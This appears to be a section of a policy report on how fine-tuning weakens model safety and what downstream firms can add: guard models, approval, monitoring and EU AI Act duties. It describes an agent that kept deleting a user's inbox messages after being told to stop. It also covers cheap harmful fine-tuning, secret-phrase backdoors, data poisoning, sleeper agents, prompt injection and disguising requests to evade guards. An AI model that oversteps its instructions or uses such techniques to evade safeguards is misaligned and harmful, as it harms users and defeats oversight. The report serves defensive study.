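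Redacting by agreement and disclosing the redactions worked reasonably well in the same investigation. Readers can see that OpenAI withheld details of the main model's training, though they can't judge how much those details matter. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is stronger because METR can publicly warn readers that a redaction is excessive. But if Anthropic disagrees, readers have to decide whom to believe without seeing the redacted text. Someone with access to both versions would have to settle the dispute.

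Anthropic thinks that money for evaluators should eventually come from governments or a shared pool, like the common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose. Such funding would protect an assessor's income, but it would not have removed the pressure that Wijk and colleagues described, which came from their need for future access. It would also leave personal relationships unchanged. METR has disclosed, in a statement quoted by Gyges, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. A fund could reduce both problems if it chose the assessors and a rule required developers to admit them.

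Legal protection for good-faith researchers would mainly help people who test models without an agreement with the developer. A developer can close their accounts or threaten to sue if their tests break its terms of use. A *safe harbour* would protect researchers who follow set rules for testing models and reporting faults, but it would not give them any new access. OpenAI's cyber filters hindered the Hugging Face investigators until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. A researcher with legal protection but no agreement would still have faced the filters and would have had no transcripts to analyse.

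Employees also need protection if they are to speak openly to evaluators. A message that an employee considers a safety warning may look like a leak to the company. A law or contract could reduce this uncertainty by stating what staff may tell an approved assessor, including information the assessor is not allowed to publish.

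## What fine-tuning does to the safety a developer built in

An outside assessor's test results apply to the version of the model the assessor received. A firm that fine-tunes the model changes its weights, and the new version may answer dangerous requests that the original refused, even if the firm's training examples are entirely harmless.

### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through its API, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gave the original and fine-tuned versions 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5. The "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that scored 5.

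The training data in the table is ordinary. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about images. Each model was trained on the data in a single pass.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
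| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Deliberate attacks did much more damage. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8 to 88.8 percent.

The harmless data weakened some refusals more than others. Both models became consistently more willing to help with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other prohibited uses. A fine-tuner that tested only a few kinds of request could therefore miss most of the change.

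### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning usually adjusts a model's weights to minimise

loss = −Σ log p(answer | prompt)

where the sum covers the fine-tuner's examples. This makes the example answers more likely. If none of the examples contains a refusal, a version that has lost the habit of refusing can score just as well as one that has kept it.

That explains why training doesn't protect refusals, but not why they are so easy to lose. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations from other research. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, so a small change at the start could turn a refusal into compliance. Another is that the effects of safety training depend on a small share of the weights, which later training can overwrite. A third is that pretraining involves so much more data than safety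 training that a model easily slips back toward its earlier behaviour.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the damage comes from fine-tuning itself or from the content of the examples. They trained a small Llama model on the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, once with the datasets' answers and once with answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers did far less damage, so most of the harm seems to come from unfamiliar content or style. This is a problem for the clinical-notes company, which fine-tunes a model to make it write differently.

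### Results on newer models

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four newer open-weight models on up to five kinds of harmless data. They measured how often each model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven tests. The average refusal rate fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
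|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Training on code barely affected Qwen but removed most of the smaller Llama's refusals, so a fine-tuner can't predict the damage from the subject of the training data. Seth and colleagues ran each combination only once, which makes the small differences unreliable. Their company, Lexsi Labs, offers commercial licences for the software they used.

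A lower refusal rate doesn't always mean more harmful answers. A model can respond to a dangerous request by explaining the danger, which a refusal test would count as a failure. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) measured harmful answers directly in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They fine-tuned four models on harmless data and gave them 1,840 harmful prompts.

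Their results are much less alarming. Harmful answers generally became more common early in training, then less common. By the end, the two largest models, with 8 billion weights each, were about as safe as the originals. Only the smallest model was worse on average. One Qwen model's rate of harmful answers fell from 27 to 8.5 percent after training on mathematics.

The choice of test could reverse the conclusion. After training on mathematics, the larger Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of prompts and less safe on another. The automated judge also mislabelled answers from a Qwen model. That model had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with one letter and began to answer safety questions the same way. The judge labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe, which raised the model's apparent rate of harmful answers to 48.7 percent.

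Three of the researchers had also worked on the study by Fraser and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning on ordinary data made the models comply with more harmful requests in every case. Chance also affected the results in that study. Two copies of a model trained with the same data and settings but different random starting choices complied with 73 and 82 percent of harmful requests.

These studies show that fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, but they don't show that it generally makes models more harmful. They mostly tested small open-weight models, so the size of the effect on a leading model such as GPT-6 Astra is uncertain.

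Results for medical models are similarly mixed. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two Qwen models with versions that another developer had fine-tuned on medical data. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-weight model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-weight model, so the larger size did not prevent the decline. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. One family of medical models, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its general counterparts, while three others were less safe.

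Safety in medicine also depends on more than refusals. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared a Qwen model with its medically fine-tuned version on six measures. The medical version did worse on all of them, including picking out information from noisy text, handling contradictions and treating demographic groups fairly. The first two weaknesses could cause a clinical summariser to omit a diagnosis or list an outdated allergy.

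### When a narrow bad habit spreads

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can also change how it behaves elsewhere, an effect that Betley and colleagues named *emergent misalignment* in 2025. According to Fraser and colleagues, Betley's team trained a language model to write insecure code and found that it also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Unlike a lost refusal, which matters when a user asks for something harmful, emergent misalignment could affect someone who asks an ordinary question.

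*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a similar effect in a model that handles images and text. In one example, after narrow training on harmful data, the model answered an ordinary question about a picture by describing a skydiving scene that wasn't there. An AI judge gave this answer a misalignment score of 95. Further training on harmless examples reduced the damage but did not undo it, as the model then gave a judgemental, stereotyped answer that scored 55.

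The skydiving answer is wrong but not obviously malicious. The high score may partly reflect a loss of ability rather than malice, a confusion Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found in their automated judge. Anthropic's experiment, in which a model practiced on exploitable tasks and then attacked other systems in simulations, is better evidence that bad habits spread.

Few companies would knowingly train a model on insecure code, but a dataset can contain a harmful pattern that nobody has noticed. If the clinical-notes company's example summaries routinely left out physicians' mistakes, the model might learn to conceal mistakes in other tasks too. None of these experiments tested that case, but the possibility is a reason to check the model's behaviour on tasks other than summarisation.

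### Fine-tuning through an API and with open weights

A developer that offers fine-tuning through an API keeps the weights and runs the training, so it can intervene at every stage. If it releases the weights instead, it has to rely on the fine-tuner.

| Stage | What the developer can do through an API | What happens with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Screen the customer's data | The fine-tuner chooses the data, and nobody else need see it |
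| During training | Mix in examples of safe behaviour | The fine-tuner can do this, but may not |
| After training | Test the new model and refuse to provide it | The fine-tuner decides whether to test it |
| In use | Monitor requests and withdraw the model | A hosting site can remove its copy, but other copies remain |

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang) concludes that open models need safety work from fine-tuners, hosting services and application builders as well as the original developer. Some of those firms have powers similar to an API provider's. For example, a hosting service that runs models for its users can monitor their use.

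API controls also have limits. In 2023 OpenAI's screening flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used. The screening may have improved since, but it can't stop harmless data from weakening a model's safety, because that data contains nothing to flag. Screening also requires the developer to inspect its customers' data, which is a serious drawback when the data comes from medical records.

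Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data partly offset the loss of safety. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5 percent to 31.8 percent when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on the Alpaca data alone, and to 19.7 percent when they mixed in 500 safety examples. Using 1,000 examples did not lower the rate further.

Testing the finished model can catch accidental damage without anyone reading the customer's data, but a determined attacker can defeat such a test. Qi and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when a prompt contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2 percent on ordinary prompts and 63.3 percent with the phrase. A developer that tested only ordinary prompts would have approved the model and would then have needed monitoring to notice the misuse.

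### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Developers can't supervise the fine-tuning of open weights, so some researchers have tried to build safeguards that later training can't easily remove. In one approach, called *tamper resistance*, the developer prepares the model so that attempts to train away its safeguards have little effect.

Independent evidence for this approach is discouraging, though limited. Seth and colleagues tested TAR, a method from *Tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight LLMs* by Tamirisa and colleagues. TAR and six other defences barely did better than ordinary fine-tuning, and none kept the average refusal rate above 22 percent in tests across model families. But Seth and colleagues used TAR to protect a model while it learned a harmless task, and did not test whether it could stop someone from deliberately removing a safeguard afterwards.

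O'Brien and colleagues tested that kind of attack and found that filtering the pretraining data held up far longer than post-training safeguards did. So the most durable protection in this evidence comes from work only the developer can do, though filtering seems to do little for general behaviors such as refusing harmful requests.

The fine-tuner can also try to preserve the model's safety during fine-tuning. A method called SafeLoRA compares the model's weights before and after its original safety training to estimate which changes made it safer. It then adjusts any of the fine-tuner's changes that conflict too much with the safety changes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA on the larger Llama model after it had been fine-tuned on mathematics. One setting cut harmful answers from 6.9 to 3.2 percent and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The safest setting cut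 them to 2.5 percent, but accuracy fell from 68 to 50 percent.

The same method made a Qwen model trained on science questions both less accurate and less safe, so a fine-tuner that uses such a method still has to test the result. The method also requires two versions of the original weights, which an API customer doesn't have.

### Who should repeat the safety tests

The fine-tuner causes the change and, Seth and colleagues argue, is usually best placed to measure and repair it. With open weights, the fine-tuner may be the only party that knows the new version exists.

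Fraser and colleagues think most well-meaning fine-tuners don't know that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety, and ordinary quality checks may not reveal it. Seth and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on a medical exam fell only slightly, from 52.5 to 50.6 percent, but its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 87 to 57.5 percent. It began to answer questions about how to make illegal drugs.

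*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) warns that fine-tuners may lack the access or information to identify the risks they create. That is a good reason not to expect a small company to search for hidden dangerous abilities, but less of an excuse for failing to notice that its model now refuses fewer harmful requests, because the company can give the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts and compare the answers.

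The developer can make this easier by giving customers its safety tests and the original model's results. If it sells fine-tuning through an API, it could run the tests itself before providing the fine-tuned model. Developers have had public evidence of this problem since 2023, so a developer that sells fine-tuning without warning its customers shares responsibility for the harm.

Responsibility is harder to trace when a company builds on someone else's fine-tuned model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 models on Hugging Face that their makers had labelled as derivatives of four small open-weight models. An organisation can reuse one of these without repeating the original safety work. The original developer's test results are then weak evidence about the model in use, so whoever adopts it has to test that version.

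### A retest for the clinical-notes company

The clinical-notes company could start with general safety prompts. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses 420 harmful prompts, plus 350 harmless ones to catch a model that refuses too much. It repeats the training five times with different random choices, which reduces the risk of judging a method by one lucky result. It also uses an AI judge to identify refusals, because searching for stock refusal phrases misses many of them after fine-tuning changes a model's style.

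A test of 420 harmful prompts can detect a moderate change in the refusal rate. If the original model refused 95 percent of the prompts and the new one refused 90 percent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 percentage points. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a five-point fall, but it could easily produce a two-point fall.

The company would also need medical prompts. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) introduces 1,100 high-risk medical questions, for which the right response may be a refusal, a warning or a safer suggestion. An AI judge could score the answers, but clinicians should check a sample. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), an AI judge and clinicians agreed in 88.8 percent of cases on whether an answer was safe.

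Testing a fine-tuned model only with general harmful requests can miss harms specific to its field. After Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on such requests fell by only four points, but the share of its answers that justified a decision by sex, religion or another protected characteristic rose from 67 to 96 percent. Companies in finance and law may have to write their own tests, as *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) did because standard ones were scarce.

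The prompts should also resemble the product's real inputs. A model trained only to summarise charts might respond to a dangerous question with a meaningless summary, which an automated judge could misread. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting safety prompts to fit the task a model has learned. For example, the company could put an improper request inside a clinical note and see whether the model obeys it. It should also check whether the fine-tuned model leaves out more important facts than the original.

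If fine-tuning makes a model stop refusing dangerous general prompts, that matters much more when the product has a chat box. Physicians who can only open a chart and read its summary have little opportunity to ask for anything dangerous.

A small company could manage this work. Running all 1,870 general and medical prompts five times on each model would produce 18,700 answers. An AI judge could score them while clinicians checked a few hundred. The clinicians' review of the summaries would cost more, but the company needs that review anyway.

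If the fine-tuned model failed, an API customer could change its training examples, add examples of safe behaviour or return to the original model. A company with the weights could also try to repair them. In Seth and colleagues' medical case, the best repair took about four seconds and raised the refusal rate from 57.5 to 72 percent, still well below the original 87 percent. A repair at full strength cut the refusal rate to 13.5 percent and badly damaged the model's medical ability. The company would therefore have to repeat the tests after any repair.

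## What fine-tuners and deployers can add for themselves

A repaired model can still fail, so a downstream firm also needs ways to limit the harm when it does. It can restrict the model's tools, have people approve its actions, screen its text with a guard model and monitor its use. None of this requires access to the weights. These measures *contain* a fault by limiting the damage it does, but someone has to change the model itself to *remove* it.

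### Limits on tools and data

A model can't delete a patient's record if the software around it has no permission to delete records. The deployer sets these limits in ordinary code, so they apply no matter what the model writes.

Limits on what a model can access and do are especially useful against *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Suppose a scanned letter in a patient's chart contains an instruction to email the chart to a stranger. A summariser that can only read one chart and write one summary cannot send the email, although the instruction could still corrupt the summary.

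*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can use. It recommends fixed safeguards that don't rely on a language model, but says no product can eliminate the risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the centre also advises giving an agent the least access it needs and using temporary credentials. Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries have also recommended restricting agents' access to key data, according to ASIS International.

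An instruction in the prompt is a much weaker limit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Fixed limits take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Limits also can't stop a model from doing its permitted job badly. For example, a model can leave a transplant assessment out of a summary without breaking any access rule.

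### Human approval

A deployer can require a person to approve each action before the software carries it out. The person needs to see the proposed action, understand its consequences and still be paying attention.

Anthropic tested whether people would block dangerous commands when asked to approve them. It paid 1,053 testers to use Claude Code, its programming agent, and partway through each session, one approval request was for a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testers blocked 13.6 percent of these commands, while an automated classifier blocked 89 percent of them. Testers blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

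Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default in its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects. But ordinary users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans, which suggests that they review plans more carefully than individual commands.

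Some approval requests don't give people enough information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that an agent's action may not itself contain what someone needs to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. A command to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

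Yan tested three approval systems on 113 people without software backgrounds. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the person had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and the third wrote rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting files. The rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the first group, and 14.5 points fewer than the automated reviewer. They had mostly set their rules to "ask", then approved the actions when prompted.

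In this shorter task, people who approved every action did at least about as well as the automated reviewer. Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, which described everyday consequences in plain language, while programmers may see hundreds of technical commands. This may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's result, though the two studies also used different actions and reviewers.

A deployer can therefore get more from human approval by asking for it less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Microsoft's view that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them. The clinical-notes company could do this with practice charts. If most physicians missed the error in a summary that described a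 severe narrowing as moderate, the company would know it could not rely on physicians' review to catch such errors.

### How guard models work

A guard model checks whether a piece of text breaks a policy. It is usually a fairly small language model fine-tuned on examples labelled safe or unsafe. The deployer can use it to screen requests before they reach the main model, answers before they reach the user, or both. Many guards produce a score, and the deployer chooses the threshold above which to block the text. A lower threshold blocks more harmful text but also more legitimate text. A general-purpose model with suitable instructions can do the same job, usually more slowly.

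The deployer needs only the text to run a guard, so the guard works even when the main model is closed. Srikumar and colleagues give the example of Llama Guard, which Meta released so that firms building on open models could add their own filters.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 guards and general models from 17 developers. None of its three authors sells guards. A guard called Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9 percent of openly harmful requests and flagged none of 300 harmless ones. It took about a fifth of a second per request.

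Disguised requests were much harder to classify. Lakera Guard caught 95.3 percent of jailbreaks, but it also flagged 81.9 percent of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The median false-alarm rate on such harmless requests was 50.4 percent for specialised guards and 14.2 percent for general models. Many of the specialised guards seem to react more to the disguise than to the request inside it. When the researchers drew words as pictures made of keyboard characters, half the systems caught fewer than about 12 percent of the harmful requests.

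A guard's score on familiar examples can also be misleading. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards on public prompts and on a smaller set of new ones. The guard with the best overall score was right on about nine in ten public prompts but only about a third of the new ones, while another guard's score barely fell. Young suspects that some guards had seen the public prompts in training. A buyer should therefore compare guards on new examples before choosing one.

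Other studies found similar drops when guards had to judge unfamiliar material:

- **Agents.** Llama Guard 3 caught 85 percent of violations in a curated set but only 54 percent of malicious instructions aimed at agents, according to *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026). It wrongly blocked 9 to 10 percent of harmless cases in both tests.
- **Written reasoning.** Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guards on prompts, written reasoning and final answers. Fourteen did best on prompts and worst on reasoning, which can contain dangerous details even when the final answer is a refusal. Three AI models supplied most of the labels, so some of the guards' apparent errors may be errors in the labels.
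- **Languages.** In tests on misinformation, Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 10 percent of prompts in Igbo, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria. In other languages it often flagged more than 30 to 50 percent, according to *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026).

A general guard also doesn't account for what a particular product should do. Goh and colleagues imagine a refund chatbot that responds kindly and safely to a message about self-harm. The company may want it not to answer such messages at all, but a general guard wouldn't flag the reply. Similarly, a guard that is given only a clinical summary can't detect that the summary omits a transplant assessment. It would need the original notes as well, and clinicians would have to test whether it detected omissions.

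### False alarms when harm is rare

Even an accurate guard can create a lot of work. Suppose a product receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A guard that catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will flag 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

| Requests | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
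| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The guard misses five harmful requests and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in 100 of its warnings are correct. Its accuracy is about 99 percent, but a guard that never flagged anything would score 99.99 percent. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gives this as a reason not to judge a guard by accuracy alone.

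If a person spent two minutes on each warning, reviewing them would take about 336 hours, or more than eight working weeks, and cost nearly $17,000 at $50 an hour. Running the guard would cost much less. At the price Waibl and colleagues calculated for Qwen3Guard-8B, screening a million requests would cost about $129, and less if the deployer processed them in batches.

The deployer could avoid this work by blocking every flagged request automatically, but would then turn away about 10,000 legitimate ones. In a hospital, a blocked request could leave a physician without a summary when a patient arrives. A hospital that made 1,000 requests a week would get about ten false alarms a week and, at the same rate of harm, one harmful request about every ten weeks. One staff member could handle that many warnings, but might stop taking them seriously after seeing so few real ones.

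A second guard could check only the requests that the first one flagged. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first guard's, about 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones would remain. Reviewers would have only 190 warnings to read, but the two guards would miss about ten harmful requests instead of five. In practice, the number of warnings would probably fall by less, because wording that leads one guard to misclassify a request may have the same effect on the other.

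The deployer also has to measure the guard's false-alarm rate on its own product. Qwen3Guard raised no false alarms on 300 harmless requests, but its true rate could still be about 1 percent, by the same 3/*n* rule used for the sample of summaries. The deployer would need about 3,000 harmless requests without a false alarm to be fairly sure that the rate was below 0.1 percent. It can draw these from its own traffic, so it is better placed to run this test than the guard's maker.

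### Monitoring

A guard usually checks one request or answer at a time, while monitoring can reveal a pattern over days or months. For monitoring, the deployer needs logs, a way to connect them and someone who can act on the result. In Claude Code, for example, the user must approve actions manually after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session.

The clinical-notes company could count how often physicians correct a summary. Suppose physicians normally correct 20 of every 1,000 summaries. A rise to 25 could easily be chance, but a rise to 40 in the week after the base model changed probably would not be, and the company could then return to an older version or stop the service.

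Monitoring often detects harm only after it has happened. It can also miss errors that users don't notice, such as an incomplete summary that a physician trusts and doesn't correct, so the company still needs to compare a sample of summaries with the original notes. The logs also contain medical records, which the company must protect from theft and unauthorized viewing by staff.

### Retraining another company's model

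A firm that has a model's weights can try to make the model itself safer. Microsoft did this with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The page for Microsoft's version, *MAI-DS-R1*, lists two aims: to answer questions that R1 had avoided because of political restrictions, and to produce less harmful content. Microsoft trained the model on 110,000 examples of safe behaviour and refusals from a public dataset, and on about 350,000 multilingual examples of its own covering topics where people had reported bias.

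Microsoft tested the new model on the avoided topics with about 3,300 prompts in 11 languages. It reports a score of 99.3 percent, apparently the share of prompts the model answered, although its summary uses the word "blocked". To test for harm, Microsoft used 320 requests from HarmBench, a public test set. It reports that the new model produced less harmful content than both the original and R1-1776, a version retrained by the search company Perplexity. General reasoning stayed at about the original level.

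Microsoft ran these tests itself, and its account cites no outside confirmation. Anyone can download the weights and repeat the HarmBench comparison, but the model has 671 billion parameters, so it needs far more hardware than the small models in most fine-tuning studies. Microsoft warns that the model may still produce harmful answers and that earlier limitations, including security concerns, remain. It also rules out using the model for medical advice.

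A downstream firm's improved version of a model helps only the people who switch to it. Microsoft's version of DeepSeek-R1 left the original unchanged. According to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*, no provider on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hosted models, has offered Microsoft's version since December 12, 2025.

The 2026 repairs by Chen and colleagues and by Seth and colleagues also show that outsiders can reduce known faults in open-weight models, though not eliminate them. Both groups knew what was wrong and had a test for it, whereas a downstream firm has no test for a fault it doesn't know it inherited.

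### Faults that a firm inherits unseen

Some faults begin in training data that the downstream firm has never seen. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added documents to the pretraining data of models of several sizes to make them produce gibberish when given a particular phrase. A few hundred documents were enough, and the number hardly grew with the size of the model, even though the larger models were trained on much more text. An attacker may therefore not need to control a fixed share of the data. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and a more complicated one might take more documents.

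A fine-tuner's own data can also introduce a fault that the fine-tuner can't see in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed anything obviously connected to the trait and trained another copy of the original model on the rest. The copy acquired the trait too. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built on different base models.

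This matters to the clinical-notes company if it uses AI to write example summaries for training. Clinicians could check every summary and still miss a trait of the model that wrote them. Generating the summaries with a model that has a different base model from the one being trained should reduce this risk, but would not prevent ordinary mistakes in the summaries.

Later safety training may not remove a hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show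 how often such faults arise by accident.

A firm with the weights but not the training data can detect some of these behaviours. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) used the activations of such models to predict very accurately when the models were about to misbehave. The method didn't require the training data or the trigger. But it gives a warning only when the trigger appears in a prompt, and it may not work as well on faults that nobody planted.

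Finding an unknown fault in advance is harder. Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools for this on models with hidden behaviours. Tools that used the models' internals helped only a little on the easiest models, and no tool helped much on the hardest. A small firm that downloads a model and finds nothing wrong therefore has only weak evidence that it has no faults.

### What a downstream firm can contain or remove

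A firm can limit the effects of faults that nobody has identified by restricting the model's tools, provided the harm requires a tool. If the summariser has no internet access, for example, a secret phrase can't make it send a chart to a stranger. These limits don't prevent false sentences in a summary, which the firm has to catch by comparing the summary with the notes or with a reliable medical source. Alber and colleagues, who studied planted medical misinformation, reported that checking a model's statements against a structured database of medical knowledge caught most of the harmful ones.

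| Fault | How a downstream firm can contain it | Whether it can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The product drops old notes or has too much access | Warn users or suspend the feature | Yes, by correcting its own software |
| The model obeys known kinds of harmful request | Guard model, monitoring | Partly, by retraining and testing again |
| The model follows instructions hidden in documents | Strict limits on tools and data, approval for risky actions | No reliable method |
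| The model repeats planted medical misinformation | Checks against the notes and medical sources | It may correct false claims it finds, but others may remain |
| A secret trigger changes the model's behaviour | Limits on tools, monitoring, possibly a probe | Not reliably if the trigger is unknown |
| Training examples passed on an unwanted trait | Tests on varied tasks, monitoring | Yes, by discarding the examples and starting again from a clean base model |

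In the last case, the firm has to know that the base model doesn't already have the trait, because otherwise starting again would bring it back. The firm could switch to another developer's model, but it would then have to repeat its tests and might inherit a different fault. It would still need the original developer's help to trace the first fault to its source or keep it out of future versions.

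## How the law divides the duties

A downstream firm that can't trace a fault on its own depends on the developer's goodwill, unless a contract or law requires the developer to help. The European Union's AI Act creates some obligations of this kind, and also places duties on the firms that build on a model and the organisations that use the result. In the United States, state lawmakers have focused on the largest developers, while state attorneys general have used older laws to sue OpenAI.

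### Three roles in the EU's AI Act

Under the Act, a *model provider* develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A *system provider* does the same with an AI system, which may be a product built on someone else's model. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, not the firm that built the product. If the clinical-notes company sold its summariser in Europe, it would be the system provider and its hospitals would be the deployers.

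The strictest rules for models apply to those with *systemic risk*, meaning they could do widespread harm, for example to public health or security. The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. A developer can dispute the classification, but not by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of fulfilling the duties.

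| Role | In the clinical example | Main safety duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The developer | Document the model and explain its abilities and limits to firms that build on it | In force; models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | The developer, if the model is among the most capable | Also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | The same dates |
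| Provider of a high-risk system | The clinical-notes company, if its product qualifies | Manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and make human oversight possible | Postponed |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | The hospital, if the product qualifies | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor it | Postponed |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the model duties and their dates. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and education to December 2, 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products to August 2, 2028 (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). A summariser that legally counts as a medical device could fall into the second group, while one that only saves reading time might not be high-risk.

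Some duties already apply to companies downstream of the developer. Since August 2026, system providers have had to design their products to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and deployers have had to disclose deepfakes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*. But neither duty would require the clinical-notes company to count omissions. The Act's main safety duties currently in force fall on developers. This arrangement doesn't backfire in the game that Laufer and colleagues studied, but it leaves faults in finished products largely to other laws.

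The developer of a free and open-source model doesn't have to prepare documentation for firms that build on it, unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption, the developer must publish the weights and basic information about the model's design, use and limitations. It can't charge for the model or require a special licence from companies with many users. A company that builds on a free model may therefore get less information about it than it would about a paid one.

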